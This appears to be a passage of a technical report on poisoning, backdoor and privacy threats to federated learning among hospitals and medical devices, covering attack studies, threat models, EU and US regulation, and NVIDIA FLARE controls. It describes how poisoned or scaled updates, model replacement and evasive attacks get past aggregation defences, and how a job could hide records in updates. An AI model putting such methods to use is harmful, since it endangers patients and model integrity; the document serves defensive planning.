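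According to TechTarget's *Healthcare ransomware attacks surge 14% amid growing cyberthreats* (2026), the research company Comparitech recorded 410 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations worldwide in the first half of 2026, of which 247 hit hospitals, clinics and other providers of direct care. Attacks on providers rose by 3% from the previous half-year, while those on other healthcare businesses, such as technology and billing companies, rose by 36%. The larger increase matters when choosing a federated learning server, because such a company may well run it.

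Official counts also miss some incidents. The Health Management Academy analyzed news reports and public announcements and found that hospitals had not told the federal government about some of the disruptions (described in Van Alstin, *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*).

Intruders can go unnoticed for months. At TriZetto, which processes payments for healthcare providers, an intruder had access to insurance records from November 2024, and the company noticed in October 2025. In a federation that trains once a day, those eleven months would span more than 300 training rounds.

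These figures show that it is reasonable to assume one of the participants has an intruder. They don't measure the chance that someone will poison a federation, because most of the intruders wanted data or a ransom, and an attacker who wants to corrupt a model must also find and understand the training system. If each hospital had, for illustration, a 2% chance per year of an intrusion deep enough to reach its training data, a federation of ten would have an 18% chance of at least one such intrusion, and a federation of fifty would have a 64% chance. A larger federation gives an attacker more hospitals to try, although each hospital has less influence.

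For consumer devices, the clearest evidence is BADBOX 2.0, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one group's control) made up largely of cheap TV boxes, projectors and similar Android products. The FBI warned in June 2025 that criminals had infected some of these products before sale and others through apps that owners installed during set-up. Google sued the operators in July 2025 and said the botnet included more than ten million devices. The devices ran versions of Android that Google had not certified, so a federation that admitted only certified phones would have excluded them, but a maker of inexpensive health sensors may have no such filter.

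Nobody appears to have publicly documented the poisoning of a deployed medical federation. This is only mildly reassuring, because few such federations exist and a successful backdoor is hard to notice. Without a documented case, every estimate of how likely such an attack is rests on simulations and other kinds of break-ins.

### The dispute over realistic attacks

Researchers have argued for years about whether the simulations exaggerate the threat. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google objected that in earlier papers on untargeted poisoning, the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of participants. Gboard had about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would mean hijacking 250 million phones. For large device federations, the researchers proposed limits of 0.1% of devices if the attacker only poisons data and 0.01% if the attacker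 manipulates updates, which requires deeper access to each device.

This argument is partly about money. An attacker who buys phones pays about $25 for each, then has to break their protections and keep up with changes in the app. Anyone with a large botnet can earn more from stolen passwords, ransomware or advertising fraud than from attacking a federation. The operators of BADBOX 2.0, for example, used it for advertising fraud and sold access to the device owners' internet connections. But the cost of an attack depends on the size of the federation. At $25 per device, 0.01% of a billion phones costs $2.5 million, while 1% of a federation of 10,000 sensors costs $2,500.

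Shejwalkar and colleagues found that even plain averaging withstood attacks well under these limits. They attribute this to the server randomly picking a small share of the devices in each round, which leaves many rounds with no attacker. When the server also limited the size of each update, the attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The result for plain averaging is less reassuring than it sounds. When 0.01% of devices send manipulated updates on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, accuracy falls from 83.4% to 73.4% according to the paper's introduction, but by about two points according to its results section. The researchers also measured damage by the best accuracy the model reached in any round, yet they note that a single enormous update completely poisons a plain average. A model could therefore reach 80% in one round, collapse in the next and still count as robust.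 This measure suits an operator who tests and keeps every version, but not one who installs whatever the last round produced.

They considered hospitals safer still. In their tests of federations between organisations, data poisoning had no effect even on plain averaging. They did not expect manipulated updates to be a major risk there either, because the participants sign contracts and professionals maintain their software. The breach figures weaken that argument, since a contract does not bind someone who has broken into a hospital's systems. The study also covered only untargeted attacks. A backdoor that affects one rare cancer is a targeted attack and would barely change the overall accuracy they measured.

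#### The 2026 study

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined this question for backdoors in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They simulated 100 participants and let the attacker control 1% to 10% of them. The server drew 10 participants at random in each round and used plain federated averaging without any defence. Omitting a defence is fairly realistic, since only three of the 14 federated learning platforms they surveyed offered an aggregation rule designed to resist poisoning.

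The researchers tested up to six backdoor attacks on images, text and tables. They compared an ideal setting, in which all participants had similar data, equal computing power and reliable connections, with a practical one in which all three varied. They averaged the attack success rate over the last tenth of the rounds, because the rate in the final round alone can be unusually high by chance.

In the ideal setting, several attacks came close to complete success on many datasets. In the practical setting the results varied widely:

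- Several attacks remained strong on CIFAR-10 photographs and on two text datasets, one of news articles and one of film reviews.
- On Texas100, a set of 67,330 hospital discharge records, only one of the four attacks remained consistently effective. It uses unusual inputs that honest participants rarely have.
- On a set of shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate when the attacker controlled a particular share of participants, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point. An operator would notice that.
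- Controlling more participants did not always help the attacker.

Chen and colleagues conclude that experiments under ideal conditions substantially overstate the risk, but that backdoors remain a real threat. The evidence supports both conclusions for the attacks they tested, but it doesn't show what weakened those attacks. The researchers partly credit random selection, but the two settings, as they describe them, differ only in how varied the participants are. They also reject enlarged updates as too conspicuous for a practical attacker, yet they list model replacement among their attacks, and it works by enlarging the update. They don't state what scaling they used. If they didn't scale the update, weak results for model replacement would be expected.

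The study has further gaps for a hospital planner. Chen and colleagues omitted their results on untargeted attacks because they were incomplete, and did not specify the triggers or how much of each malicious participant's data was poisoned. They focused on devices, and a hospital would take part far more often than their simulated participants did.

### How often an attacker gets a turn

Chen and colleagues argue that common assumptions are unrealistic. They calculate that if the server draws 10 of 100 devices at random each round, a given device has a probability of 0.1 of being drawn in one round and $0.1^5 = 0.00001$ of being drawn in five consecutive rounds. They therefore call an attack lasting five rounds almost impossible.

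The arithmetic is right for one device and five particular rounds, but an attacker may control several devices and can wait. If the attacker controls five of the 100, the chance that at least one of them takes part in a given round is

$$1 - \binom{95}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10} \approx 0.42$$

The chance that at least one attacker is present in each of five given consecutive rounds is $0.42^5$, or about 1.2% using the unrounded probability, which is over a thousand times higher. Chen and colleagues' runs on text and tables lasted 500 rounds, which gives about a 98% chance of at least one such streak. Even a single compromised device takes part in about 50 of those rounds, though rarely in consecutive ones.

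Their other calculation concerns an attacker who wants at least four compromised devices in a round with 99% probability. This takes 69 of the 100 devices, rather than the 71 they report, because the server can't draw the same device twice in one round. The correction doesn't change their conclusion that such an attacker is implausible. But many attacks need far less, and model replacement can work with one update in one round.

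The comparison below adds two cases. The first applies the 0.01% limit to the Japanese keyboard model described earlier, with 6,500 phones in each round, and assumes every phone is equally likely to be chosen. The second is one hacked hospital in a federation of ten. The last column assumes all participants have equal weight.

| Attacker controls | Rounds with at least one attacker | Present in five given rounds running | Weight of one attacker's update |
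|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 devices, 10 drawn | 10% | 0.001% | 10% |
| 5 of 100 devices, 10 drawn | 42% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 0.01% of phones, 6,500 drawn | 48% | 2.5% | 0.015% |
| 1 of 10 hospitals, all taking part | 100% | 100% | 10% |

For the keyboard, random selection keeps attackers out of only about half of the rounds. The main protection is that each phone's update has very little weight, but an attacker can cancel that by enlarging the update unless the server limits its size. Neither random selection nor low weight hinders a hacked hospital, so studies that find attacks on phones unrealistic provide little evidence about a federation of ten hospitals.

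### Threat models for hospitals and devices

The entries below are starting assumptions, judged from the evidence above, and a particular federation may have good reasons to change them. The range of 1% to 10% for small federations of devices follows Chen and colleagues' experiments, because the lower limits from 2021 were meant for systems with thousands to billions of devices.

| Attacker | Controls and knows | Likely aim | Among hospitals | Among devices |
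|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider with routine access | Records and labels at one site, but not the update | Wrong results for one group, sabotage, money | Assume one site, in every round | An owner can feed false data to a device; minor unless many do so |
| Intruder at a participant | Local data, the update and the current shared model | Backdoor, useless model, extortion | Assume at least one site, in every round | Assume a few devices, or all of one type if they share a flaw |
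| Botnet operator | Many real devices at once | Mostly fraud, possibly poisoning for a client | Relevant only to fleets of monitors or sensors | Up to 0.1% in a very large federation, 1% to 10% in a small one |
| Creator of fake participants | Any number of invented devices and their updates | Influence without hacking | Unlikely, since the hospitals know one another | Assume it wherever registration is open |
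| Honest-but-curious server | Every individual update, over many rounds | Patient data | Assume it, even with a trusted operator | Assume it |
| Hacked or malicious server | All updates and the model that everyone receives | Patient data, control of the model | Plan for it, especially if an outside company runs the server | Plan for it; one break-in affects every device |
| Curious participant | The shared model in each round | Other participants' data | Assume it | Assume it, since outsiders can often enrol |
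| Supplier of the starting model | The parameters before the first round | Backdoor in many organisations at once | Plan for it if the model comes from outside | Plan for it if the model comes from outside |
| Nobody (honest error) | Faulty data or software at one site | None | Expect it regularly | Expect it constantly |

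## What regulators require and which attackers they assume

Hospitals and device manufacturers already have legal duties to protect patient data and keep diagnostic software safe, but legislators wrote few of these with federated learning in mind. Among the binding rules compared below, only the EU's AI Act names data poisoning in its requirements, and those requirements won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Non-binding guidance lists more attacks. Two such documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, are the final *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) and the draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025).

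| Instrument | Whom it binds | Status in October 2026 | Attacks on training that it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Anyone who processes personal data in the EU | In force | None |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors | In force; stricter version proposed | None |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Mainly manufacturers | In force; revision proposed | None |
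| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Data poisoning, model poisoning |
| Section 524B, US device law | Manufacturers of connectable devices | In force | None |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Nobody | Final, February 2026 | Mainly covers software and networks |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Nobody | Draft, January 2025 | Data poisoning, backdoors |
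| NIS2 Directive | Larger hospitals, device makers, cloud companies | In force through national laws | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products, except medical devices | Reporting duties apply; the rest from 11 December 2027 | None in its list of requirements |
| European Health Data Space | Holders and users of health data | In force; most rules on research use apply from March 2029 | None |
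| NIST taxonomy of attacks | Nobody | Published March 2025 | Data poisoning, model poisoning, backdoors |

### When updates and models count as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about people whom others could identify by any means reasonably likely to be used. It doesn't cover anonymous information, so it doesn't restrict where a hospital sends its model updates if they are anonymous. If they aren't, every round of training sends patient data to the server.

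AEPD and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, addressed federated learning in a June 2025 report. They say personal data may be present in the training records, the updates and the finished model. They accept that reconstructing records from updates is difficult and recovers only a fraction of them, but they want the organisation responsible for the data to assess the risk case by case when it designs the system. The report is a useful checklist but not a ruling, since they state that it is not an EDPS policy position.

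The main text on finished models is Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. Under this opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone extracts data about people in the training set from the model itself or obtains such data by querying it. The Board expects documented evidence, including tests against known attacks such as membership inference, which reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data. AEPD adds that a federation should assess the local models that participants exchange.

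The Board gives no number for "insignificant". If testers reconstructed three recognisable X-rays from the updates of a hospital that holds 8,000, the rate would be 0.04%, but it would be hard to call the updates anonymous for those three patients.

Whether model updates count as personal data can also depend on who receives them. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify the people concerned. A server operator who sees only the sum of ten updates therefore has a stronger argument that the data is not personal than one who sees each hospital's update separately, but the hospitals would need tests to support that argument. The cautious course is to treat updates as personal data until such tests exist.

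### Poisoning under privacy law

The GDPR also protects the integrity of personal data. Hospitals must take security measures appropriate to the risk. Before they process health records on a large scale, they must also carry out an impact assessment that describes the processing, its risks and the safeguards. The AEPD thinks federated learning can help a project pass this assessment because the records stay where they are.

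Under the GDPR, unauthorised alteration of personal data counts as a breach, so an intruder who relabels pneumonia X-rays in a hospital's archive has caused one, even if no records leave the hospital. An intruder who instead multiplies the hospital's model update by ten, without altering the records, could do more damage to the model. But this may not be a breach, and might not have to be reported under the GDPR, unless the update itself is personal data.

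The AEPD and the EDPS name data poisoning and model poisoning, and include updates altered in transit. They write that detecting outliers usually mitigates data poisoning, which is too optimistic given the evasive attacks by Fenaux and colleagues. One of their report's suggestions for checking data quality is to give more weight to participants whose data resemble the others', but this would also penalise an honest participant with unusual data, such as a children's hospital. They are more cautious about privately owned devices, which they consider difficult to protect.

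In the United States, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires "reasonable and appropriate" administrative, physical and technical safeguards for electronic patient data, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*. The rule also requires an analysis of risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the data. A US hospital in a federation should therefore include the computer it uses to train the model in that analysis, although the rule doesn't mention machine learning.

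HIPAA offers two ways to show that data no longer identifies patients. A hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and dates, or an expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. A model update contains no names, but removing identifiers is not enough if the hospital knows that the remaining data could identify someone. Expert determination is the safer choice because researchers have published ways to reconstruct training data from updates.

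HHS proposed a stricter HIPAA Security Rule on 27 December 2024 (*HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*). It would make encryption and yearly penetration tests mandatory, and HHS wrote in the explanatory text that patient data in AI training data and prediction models falls under HIPAA. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the projected date has moved from May 2026 to July 2027 and that the government now lists the proposal as a "long-term action". Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) points out that even the new date is only a projection. A federation should therefore plan under the existing rule.

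### Medical devices in the EU

A model that helps doctors diagnose patients is normally a medical device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires its manufacturer to develop software according to the state of the art, including information security, and to specify protections against unauthorised access. Most diagnostic software needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. That requirement makes the software a high-risk system under the AI Act.

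Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data ("data poisoning"), on pre-trained components used in training ("model poisoning"), on the model's inputs, and on confidentiality.

Article 15's terms don't quite fit federated learning. It uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pre-trained components, such as the starting model. A manipulated update from a participant isn't clearly such a component, and it doesn't change the training data either. Article 15 also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but a malicious hospital in a federation is an authorised participant. However, the article's examples of attacks aren't limited to third parties, and its general duty of robustness covers the whole system, so a provider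 would be unwise to argue that manipulated updates fall outside the law. No court appears to have decided whether they do.

The AI Act doesn't regulate federated learning as such. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mentions technology that brings algorithms to the data and trains without copying the raw data between parties. This description fits federated learning, but the recital presents the technology as a way to protect privacy and doesn't mention the attacks it makes easier.

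The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to separately listed high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reasons given include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

A system already on the market by the relevant date doesn't have to meet the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. The regulation doesn't specify whether retraining a model without changing its structure counts as a significant design change, so a manufacturer that plans to retrain a federated model regularly can't rely on this exemption. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which may include systems for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030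 even if the design hasn't changed.

The requirements could also be narrowed before they apply. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where product law already protects people equally well, so that manufacturers can skip the matching AI Act duty. Article 15 is among the provisions it may limit. But the Medical Device Regulation doesn't name any attack on training, so it would be hard to justify removing the poisoning requirement by claiming equal protection. A separate proposal from December 2025, which is not yet law, would go further and make the device rules the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

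### Medical devices in the United States

The binding US rule is Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022. Manufacturers of "cyber devices" must demonstrate reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device select updates guidance*. A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The training server might count as a related system if it delivers new models to devices in use, but the statute doesn't say so.

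The FDA's cybersecurity guidance explains what evidence the agency expects, such as a threat model and security tests. RAPS's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance* reports that the February 2026 edition includes changes to match new quality management rules, which rely largely on ISO 13485. In the 2023 edition, the FDA advised manufacturers to treat hospital networks as hostile and assume that an attacker can alter, drop and replay messages. In federated learning, such an attacker could replace a hospital's model update on its way to the server. Encryption and digital signatures defend against that, but not against a hospital that signs its own poisoned update.

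The FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices lists threats much closer to those a federation faces: data poisoning, backdoors planted during training, pre-trained models with inherent biases and leakage of training data. At a minimum, the FDA asks manufacturers to run penetration tests and fuzz tests (which use malformed inputs), and to explain why their tests suit the model's risks. Manufacturers should also describe who can access the data and how they encrypt it or remove identifying details.

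These two tests find weaknesses in software. A backdoored classifier can pass both, because it processes every X-ray without crashing and nobody needs to break in to activate it. The draft's recommendations on measuring performance are more useful here. The FDA wants manufacturers to report results for each clinical site, make of scanner and patient group, and to keep test data hidden from the developers. A backdoor that affects one scanner's images would be more visible in these separate results than in the overall accuracy.

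The draft's cybersecurity section never mentions federated learning, but it does recommend secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties train a model without revealing their data to one another. It lists this among the controls against forged data that biases a model. However, the technique doesn't check whether the data is genuine, and forged updates are harder to detect when the server can't see individual updates. Differential privacy, which is on the same list, is a better fit because it limits how much one person's or participant's data can change the result. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how much this reduces accuracy.

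The draft had still not been finalised in early 2026, when it was on the FDA's "B-list" of lower-priority guidance documents. Reviewers are already raising its concerns, however, so it gives manufacturers a good idea of what a review will cover. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a dramatic increase in questions about data poisoning and similar risks, even for products whose only connection is a USB port. It also points to CR515:2025, an FDA-recognised report by AAMI, a US medical technology association, on the security of machine-learning devices.

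A federation may also want to retrain its model after the sale. US manufacturers can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what effects they could have. Changes within the approved plan don't need a new application. The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans on 4 December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) instead gives 18 August 2025, the date of a later edition. A plan for a federation would need to cover new hospitals joining, because each one changes the training data.

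### Connected products and hospital networks

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from baby monitors to industrial sensors, but excludes products under the Medical Device Regulation. It therefore covers a wristband sold for fitness but not similar hardware sold as a heart monitor for patients. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, they must also design products securely and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period.

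The European Union confirmed in its 2026 amendments that high-risk AI systems that meet certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Medical devices can't qualify this way because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes them. A fitness wristband doesn't need to, since a wellness product is usually not a high-risk AI system. Its maker must secure the wristband but has no AI Act duty to prevent poisoning of the model that thousands of wristbands train.

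NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of essential services, generally applies to hospitals with at least 50 staff and to many device makers and cloud companies. These organizations must manage risks from any source, including suppliers, and send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Each member state implements the directive through its own laws, so hospitals in different countries may face different requirements. The directive requires measures such as access control and staff training, which make it harder to break into a computer used to train a model, but it doesn't require checks on what that computer sends.

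The European Health Data Space will let researchers and companies apply for permission to use health records from across the EU for purposes that include training algorithms for medical devices. Applicants must work in a secure processing environment and may take out only non-personal data. If a federation relies on this route, any model update that counts as personal data couldn't leave the environment. Hospitals that train on their own records under another legal basis can continue to do so.

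### Voluntary guidance and standards

NIST's voluntary guidance is some of the clearest official guidance on malicious participants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists model poisoning under availability, integrity and supply-chain attacks. A manipulated update belongs under the first two. Article 15 uses "model poisoning" in a sense closest to the supply-chain entry.

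Vassilev and colleagues also acknowledge that the defences have limits. Robust aggregation can exclude many malicious updates, but an attacker who takes the defence into account can get around it. Limiting the size of updates and adding noise reduce the damage but do not fully prevent it, and they usually reduce the model's accuracy. A manufacturer who cites NIST in an application should therefore not present any of these defences as a complete solution.

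The European standards body ETSI sets basic security requirements for AI systems in EN 304 223, which covers threats including data poisoning. Its older EN 303 645 covers consumer devices and prohibits, for example, giving every unit the same default password. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, leaves the manufacturer to identify hazards, so the risk file covers poisoning only if the manufacturer includes it. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation set up a management system for AI but doesn't certify that a particular model can withstand an attack.

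### Ten hospitals, one device and two markets

Suppose a German company trains a pneumonia classifier with ten hospitals in the EU. The company runs the server and wants to start selling the classifier in the EU and the United States in March 2028.

Before training, the hospitals and the company carry out an impact assessment. If they decide together why and how to use the records, they are probably joint controllers under the GDPR and must agree on who is responsible for what. They treat updates as personal data for now. The AI Act will require the company to use training data of suitable quality, but the company can't inspect the images, so each hospital has to check its own labels and document the result. The European Union also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with third parties that supply components or processes for it. This rule arguably covers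 hospitals that supply updates, and the amended AI Act allows fines for breaches.

The amended AI Act lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but only if other parties don't receive or access it. Each hospital can run the bias check locally and report the model's accuracy for each group. If one group at a small hospital has only two patients, the reported accuracy might still reveal something about them.

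In the EU, a notified body reviews the classifier under the Medical Device Regulation. The first version could qualify for the exemption if it is sold in March 2028, five months before Article 15 applies. The company still prepares evidence on poisoning because it intends to retrain the model every few months.

**For the United States**, the company submits a threat model that covers both the hostile network described in the FDA's guidance and a hospital that sends poisoned updates. It reports accuracy by hospital and by scanner and includes a change control plan for retraining. It also needs to show that a model trained on European patients works on American ones. HIPAA doesn't bind the ten hospitals merely because the product is sold in the United States, although it binds the American hospitals that use it. If the finished model isn't anonymous, delivering it to American customers would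 probably count as a transfer of personal data out of the EU, which needs its own legal safeguards. The tests that the European Data Protection Board describes therefore also matter for exports.

An attack can start several reporting deadlines at once. Suppose one hospital finds at 9:00 on a Monday that an intruder has relabelled its X-rays. If the incident is significant under NIS2, the hospital must send a first warning to the national authority or response team by 9:00 on Tuesday and a fuller notification by Thursday. Under the GDPR, it must also notify the data protection authority by Thursday, unless the breach is unlikely to put patients at risk. If the classifier is already in use and has contributed to a serious incident, its manufacturer has at most 15 days to report the incident under the EU device rules, and less if a patient has died.

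None of these deadlines covers warning the other nine hospitals. If the federation trains once a day, three more rounds could include the poisoned data by Thursday morning. The hospitals' contract needs to require a much faster warning and specify who may stop the training.

### Attackers the rules cover

None of these instruments specifies how many malicious participants a federation must withstand or sets a maximum attack success rate. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the use. The comparison below applies the rules to the attackers from the threat models above. "Covered" means that at least one binding rule requires some protection, even if the law doesn't name the attack.

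| Attacker | What the rules cover | What they leave to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Insider with routine access | Covered by duties to control access and protect records; Article 15 adds data poisoning from 2028 | How to find false labels from someone with permission to edit them |
| Intruder at a participant | Covered by privacy law and NIS2 | How much one hospital's update may change the model |
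| Attacker on the network | Covered by security duties; the FDA describes this attacker in detail | Choice of encryption and signatures |
| Botnet operator | Partly covered by the Cyber Resilience Act for consumer products and by device law for medical ones | The share of hijacked devices to plan for |
| Creator of fake participants | Not addressed specifically | Who may join, and how to verify them |
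| Honest-but-curious server | Covered if updates are personal data | Whether the server may see individual updates |
| Hacked or malicious server | Covered as a security risk, especially if the operator falls under NIS2 | How participants can check the model they receive |
| Curious participant | Covered if the shared model is personal data | Tests of what the model reveals in each round |
| Supplier of the starting model | Named in Article 15 from 2028; the FDA's draft mentions biased pre-trained models | How to test a model whose training data nobody can inspect |
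| Nobody (honest error) | Covered by quality and risk management for medical devices | When to exclude an unusual but honest hospital |

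## Admitting participants and securing their sites

The rules leave the hospitals to decide who may join and how to verify participants. The hospitals also need protection from the server, because it sends each of them a program that runs on patient data. NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source federated learning framework, has documented controls for both problems.

### The agreement between the hospitals

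Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, recommend starting with a written agreement. It should assign responsibilities under data protection law, control access to code and models, and set out what happens if a patient withdraws consent or a hospital leaves. It should also include a plan for responding to poisoning, with a way to restore an earlier model. The review *Federated learning in cancer imaging* adds that the partners should define who controls network access, starts the training, approves updates and responds to incidents.

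No law sets a deadline for a hacked hospital to warn the other nine, so the agreement has to set one. It could require a warning within two hours of a suspected intrusion and let any hospital stop taking part immediately.

The hospitals also need to agree on liability. NVIDIA distributes FLARE "as is", under a licence that makes nobody legally responsible for damage, although other companies may sell support that includes indemnification. NVIDIA also notes that collaborators usually have no specific data use agreement, because the records stay where they are. Hospitals whose updates may count as personal data shouldn't rely on that reasoning.

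Costs can also cause disputes, because each hospital pays for the computing that others request. Ellrott and colleagues warn that too many jobs could block a hospital's machines or run up a large cloud bill. A monthly limit on computing time would prevent both.

### Issuing certificates

A certificate is a digital document that links a participant's name to a cryptographic key. The participant keeps a matching private key and proves its identity by signing with it. In FLARE, the Project Admin, who runs the federation, issues the certificates.

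In FLARE's centralised method, the Project Admin also creates every hospital's private key and sends it in a password-protected "startup kit". Anyone who obtains a kit and its password can pose as the hospital. NVIDIA's *Identity Security* advises sending the password separately and acknowledges that security depends on trusting the people who handle the kits.

NVIDIA's *Distributed Provisioning* describes a safer method, in which the private key never leaves the hospital:

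1. The hospital's administrator writes a short file with the names of the project, the site and the organisation. FLARE then creates a private key and a certificate request.
2. The administrator sends only the request to the Project Admin.
3. The Project Admin approves it and returns a signed package with the hospital's certificate, the server's address and the root certificate, which participants use to check all the others.
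4. The Project Admin also sends the root certificate's fingerprint, a short code computed from it, through a separate trusted channel such as a phone call.
5. The hospital's software compares this fingerprint with the package and builds the startup kit.

Checking the fingerprint protects against an attacker who intercepts the package and substitutes another root certificate and server. FLARE doesn't enforce this check, so the agreement should require it.

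FLARE can't verify that the request comes from the hospital, so before approving it, the Project Admin should call the hospital on a publicly listed number and confirm that the administrator works there. The Project Admin's signing key needs even more protection, because a thief could use it to create credentials for any number of fake hospitals.

The safer method doesn't directly support trusted execution environments or homomorphic encryption, which lets a server combine encrypted updates, because both need matching settings at every site. A federation that wants either must use the centralised method and protect the startup kits.

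### Signing every update

By default, FLARE uses mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which the hospital and the server both prove their identity. Each message also carries a token that the server signed and issued to the hospital at login.

The token links a message to a logged-in participant, but it isn't the hospital's signature on the update. If a hospital denies sending a damaging update, the token can't prove otherwise, because the server also knows the token and could have attached it to a different message.

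Each hospital should sign every update with its own private key. The signature should cover the update, the round number and a fingerprint of the shared model from which training started. The round number prevents an attacker from passing off an old update as a new one. FLARE lets developers add their own components where results leave a site, so a federation should be able to add these signatures without rewriting the framework.

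### What a hospital should be able to refuse

A malicious server, or a researcher with permission to submit jobs, could send a program that searches the hospital's files instead of training a model. Before version 2.2.1, FLARE's server controlled what each user could do. Now each hospital sets its own policy, and its own machine enforces it. Before a job starts, the machine checks whether the submitter may run jobs there and, if the job includes custom code, whether they may supply it. A hospital can therefore reject a job that the server has accepted. It can also block remote shell commands, which can list or read files on its machine.

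NVIDIA's sample policy lets lead researchers submit jobs to any site but bring custom code only to sites in their own organisation. However, it gives the Project Admin every right, so an intruder who takes over that account could run anything at a hospital that copied the sample. Hospitals should remove the rights that the Project Admin doesn't need.

If a hospital forbids custom code, FLARE loads only the software components on the hospital's approved list. According to NVIDIA's *Unsafe Component Detection*, this check would block a job that tried to start other programs with a standard Python tool. FLARE skips the check for jobs with permission to bring custom code. NVIDIA also warns that the list doesn't replace reviewing each job or isolating the software that runs it.

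The list supplied with FLARE leaves out model classes, so the ten hospitals would have to add their pneumonia classifier. Two people could review the classifier and its training code, and every hospital could then install that exact version and forbid custom code. Each new version would go through the same review. This is slower than letting researchers send code whenever they like, but a diagnostic model doesn't usually need new code every day.

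A hospital can also set filters that check incoming models or change outgoing results. According to NVIDIA's *Site Policy Management*, these filters apply to every job, but FLARE applies no such privacy controls if the hospital hasn't created a privacy policy file. The hospital's filters run before any that come with the job, so a malicious filter in the job could add patient data to a result after the hospital's filters have processed it. This is another reason to review the job's code.

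Loading a model file can run hidden code if the file uses pickle, a common Python format. FLARE uses a safer format for messages between the server and the hospitals, but a hospital should also refuse any starting model from elsewhere that it can't load safely.

### Isolating the training machine

The training machine should hold a copy of the images it needs and have no access to the hospital's clinical systems. An intruder who gets in through the federation then can't reach the image archive or the bedside monitors. In the pathology federation described in *Navigating real-world challenges*, University Hospital Zürich put its machine in a research network. The server accepted connections only from the participants' addresses, and the participants approved the server's address in their own settings.

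Hospitals can take part in federated learning without accepting incoming connections. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* (Tölle et al., 2025) describes a network that linked eight German university hospitals to a server in Heidelberg. The hospitals opened every connection from inside their own networks, using encryption and a password, and the server accepted connections only from approved addresses.

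The firewall should also block all outgoing traffic except to the server. This stops a malicious program from sending records to another address, but the program could still hide them in the update. An update for McMahan and colleagues' small digit-recognition network is about 6.7 megabytes if each parameter uses four bytes, enough for more than 3,000 patient notes of 2,000 characters each. Only a code review is likely to prevent this kind of theft.

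Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026), in *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, connected hospitals in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig through a relay outside the hospitals' firewalls. They consider it an advantage that installing their software, TheODen, requires no coordination with hospital IT departments. But TheODen has a mode in which the server sends commands that run directly on the hospital's machine, and a firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't limit what those commands can do. The trial used only public images, so the risk was low, but leaving out the IT department would be unwise with patient data. Ellrott and colleagues recommend involving IT and security teams early because those discussions can take the longest.

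### Checking data that stays at the hospital

A secure machine can still train on bad data. Since nobody can inspect the combined training set, each hospital has to check its own data and share only the results of those checks.

**Schema and range checks** look for missing fields, impossible values and files in the wrong format. They catch a patient aged 430 but not a pneumonia X-ray labelled "healthy", because "healthy" is a valid label. An attacker who knows the format can easily create data that passes these checks.

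Label audits can find such false labels, but relabelling a random sample may not be enough. If an insider has flipped 80 of a hospital's 8,000 X-ray labels, a sample of 200 will contain about two of them. If honest doctors disagree on 5% of X-rays, the sample will also contain about ten ordinary disagreements, so the two flipped labels won't stand out. To help find them, auditors could compare labels with the original radiology reports and recheck every label that somebody changed later.

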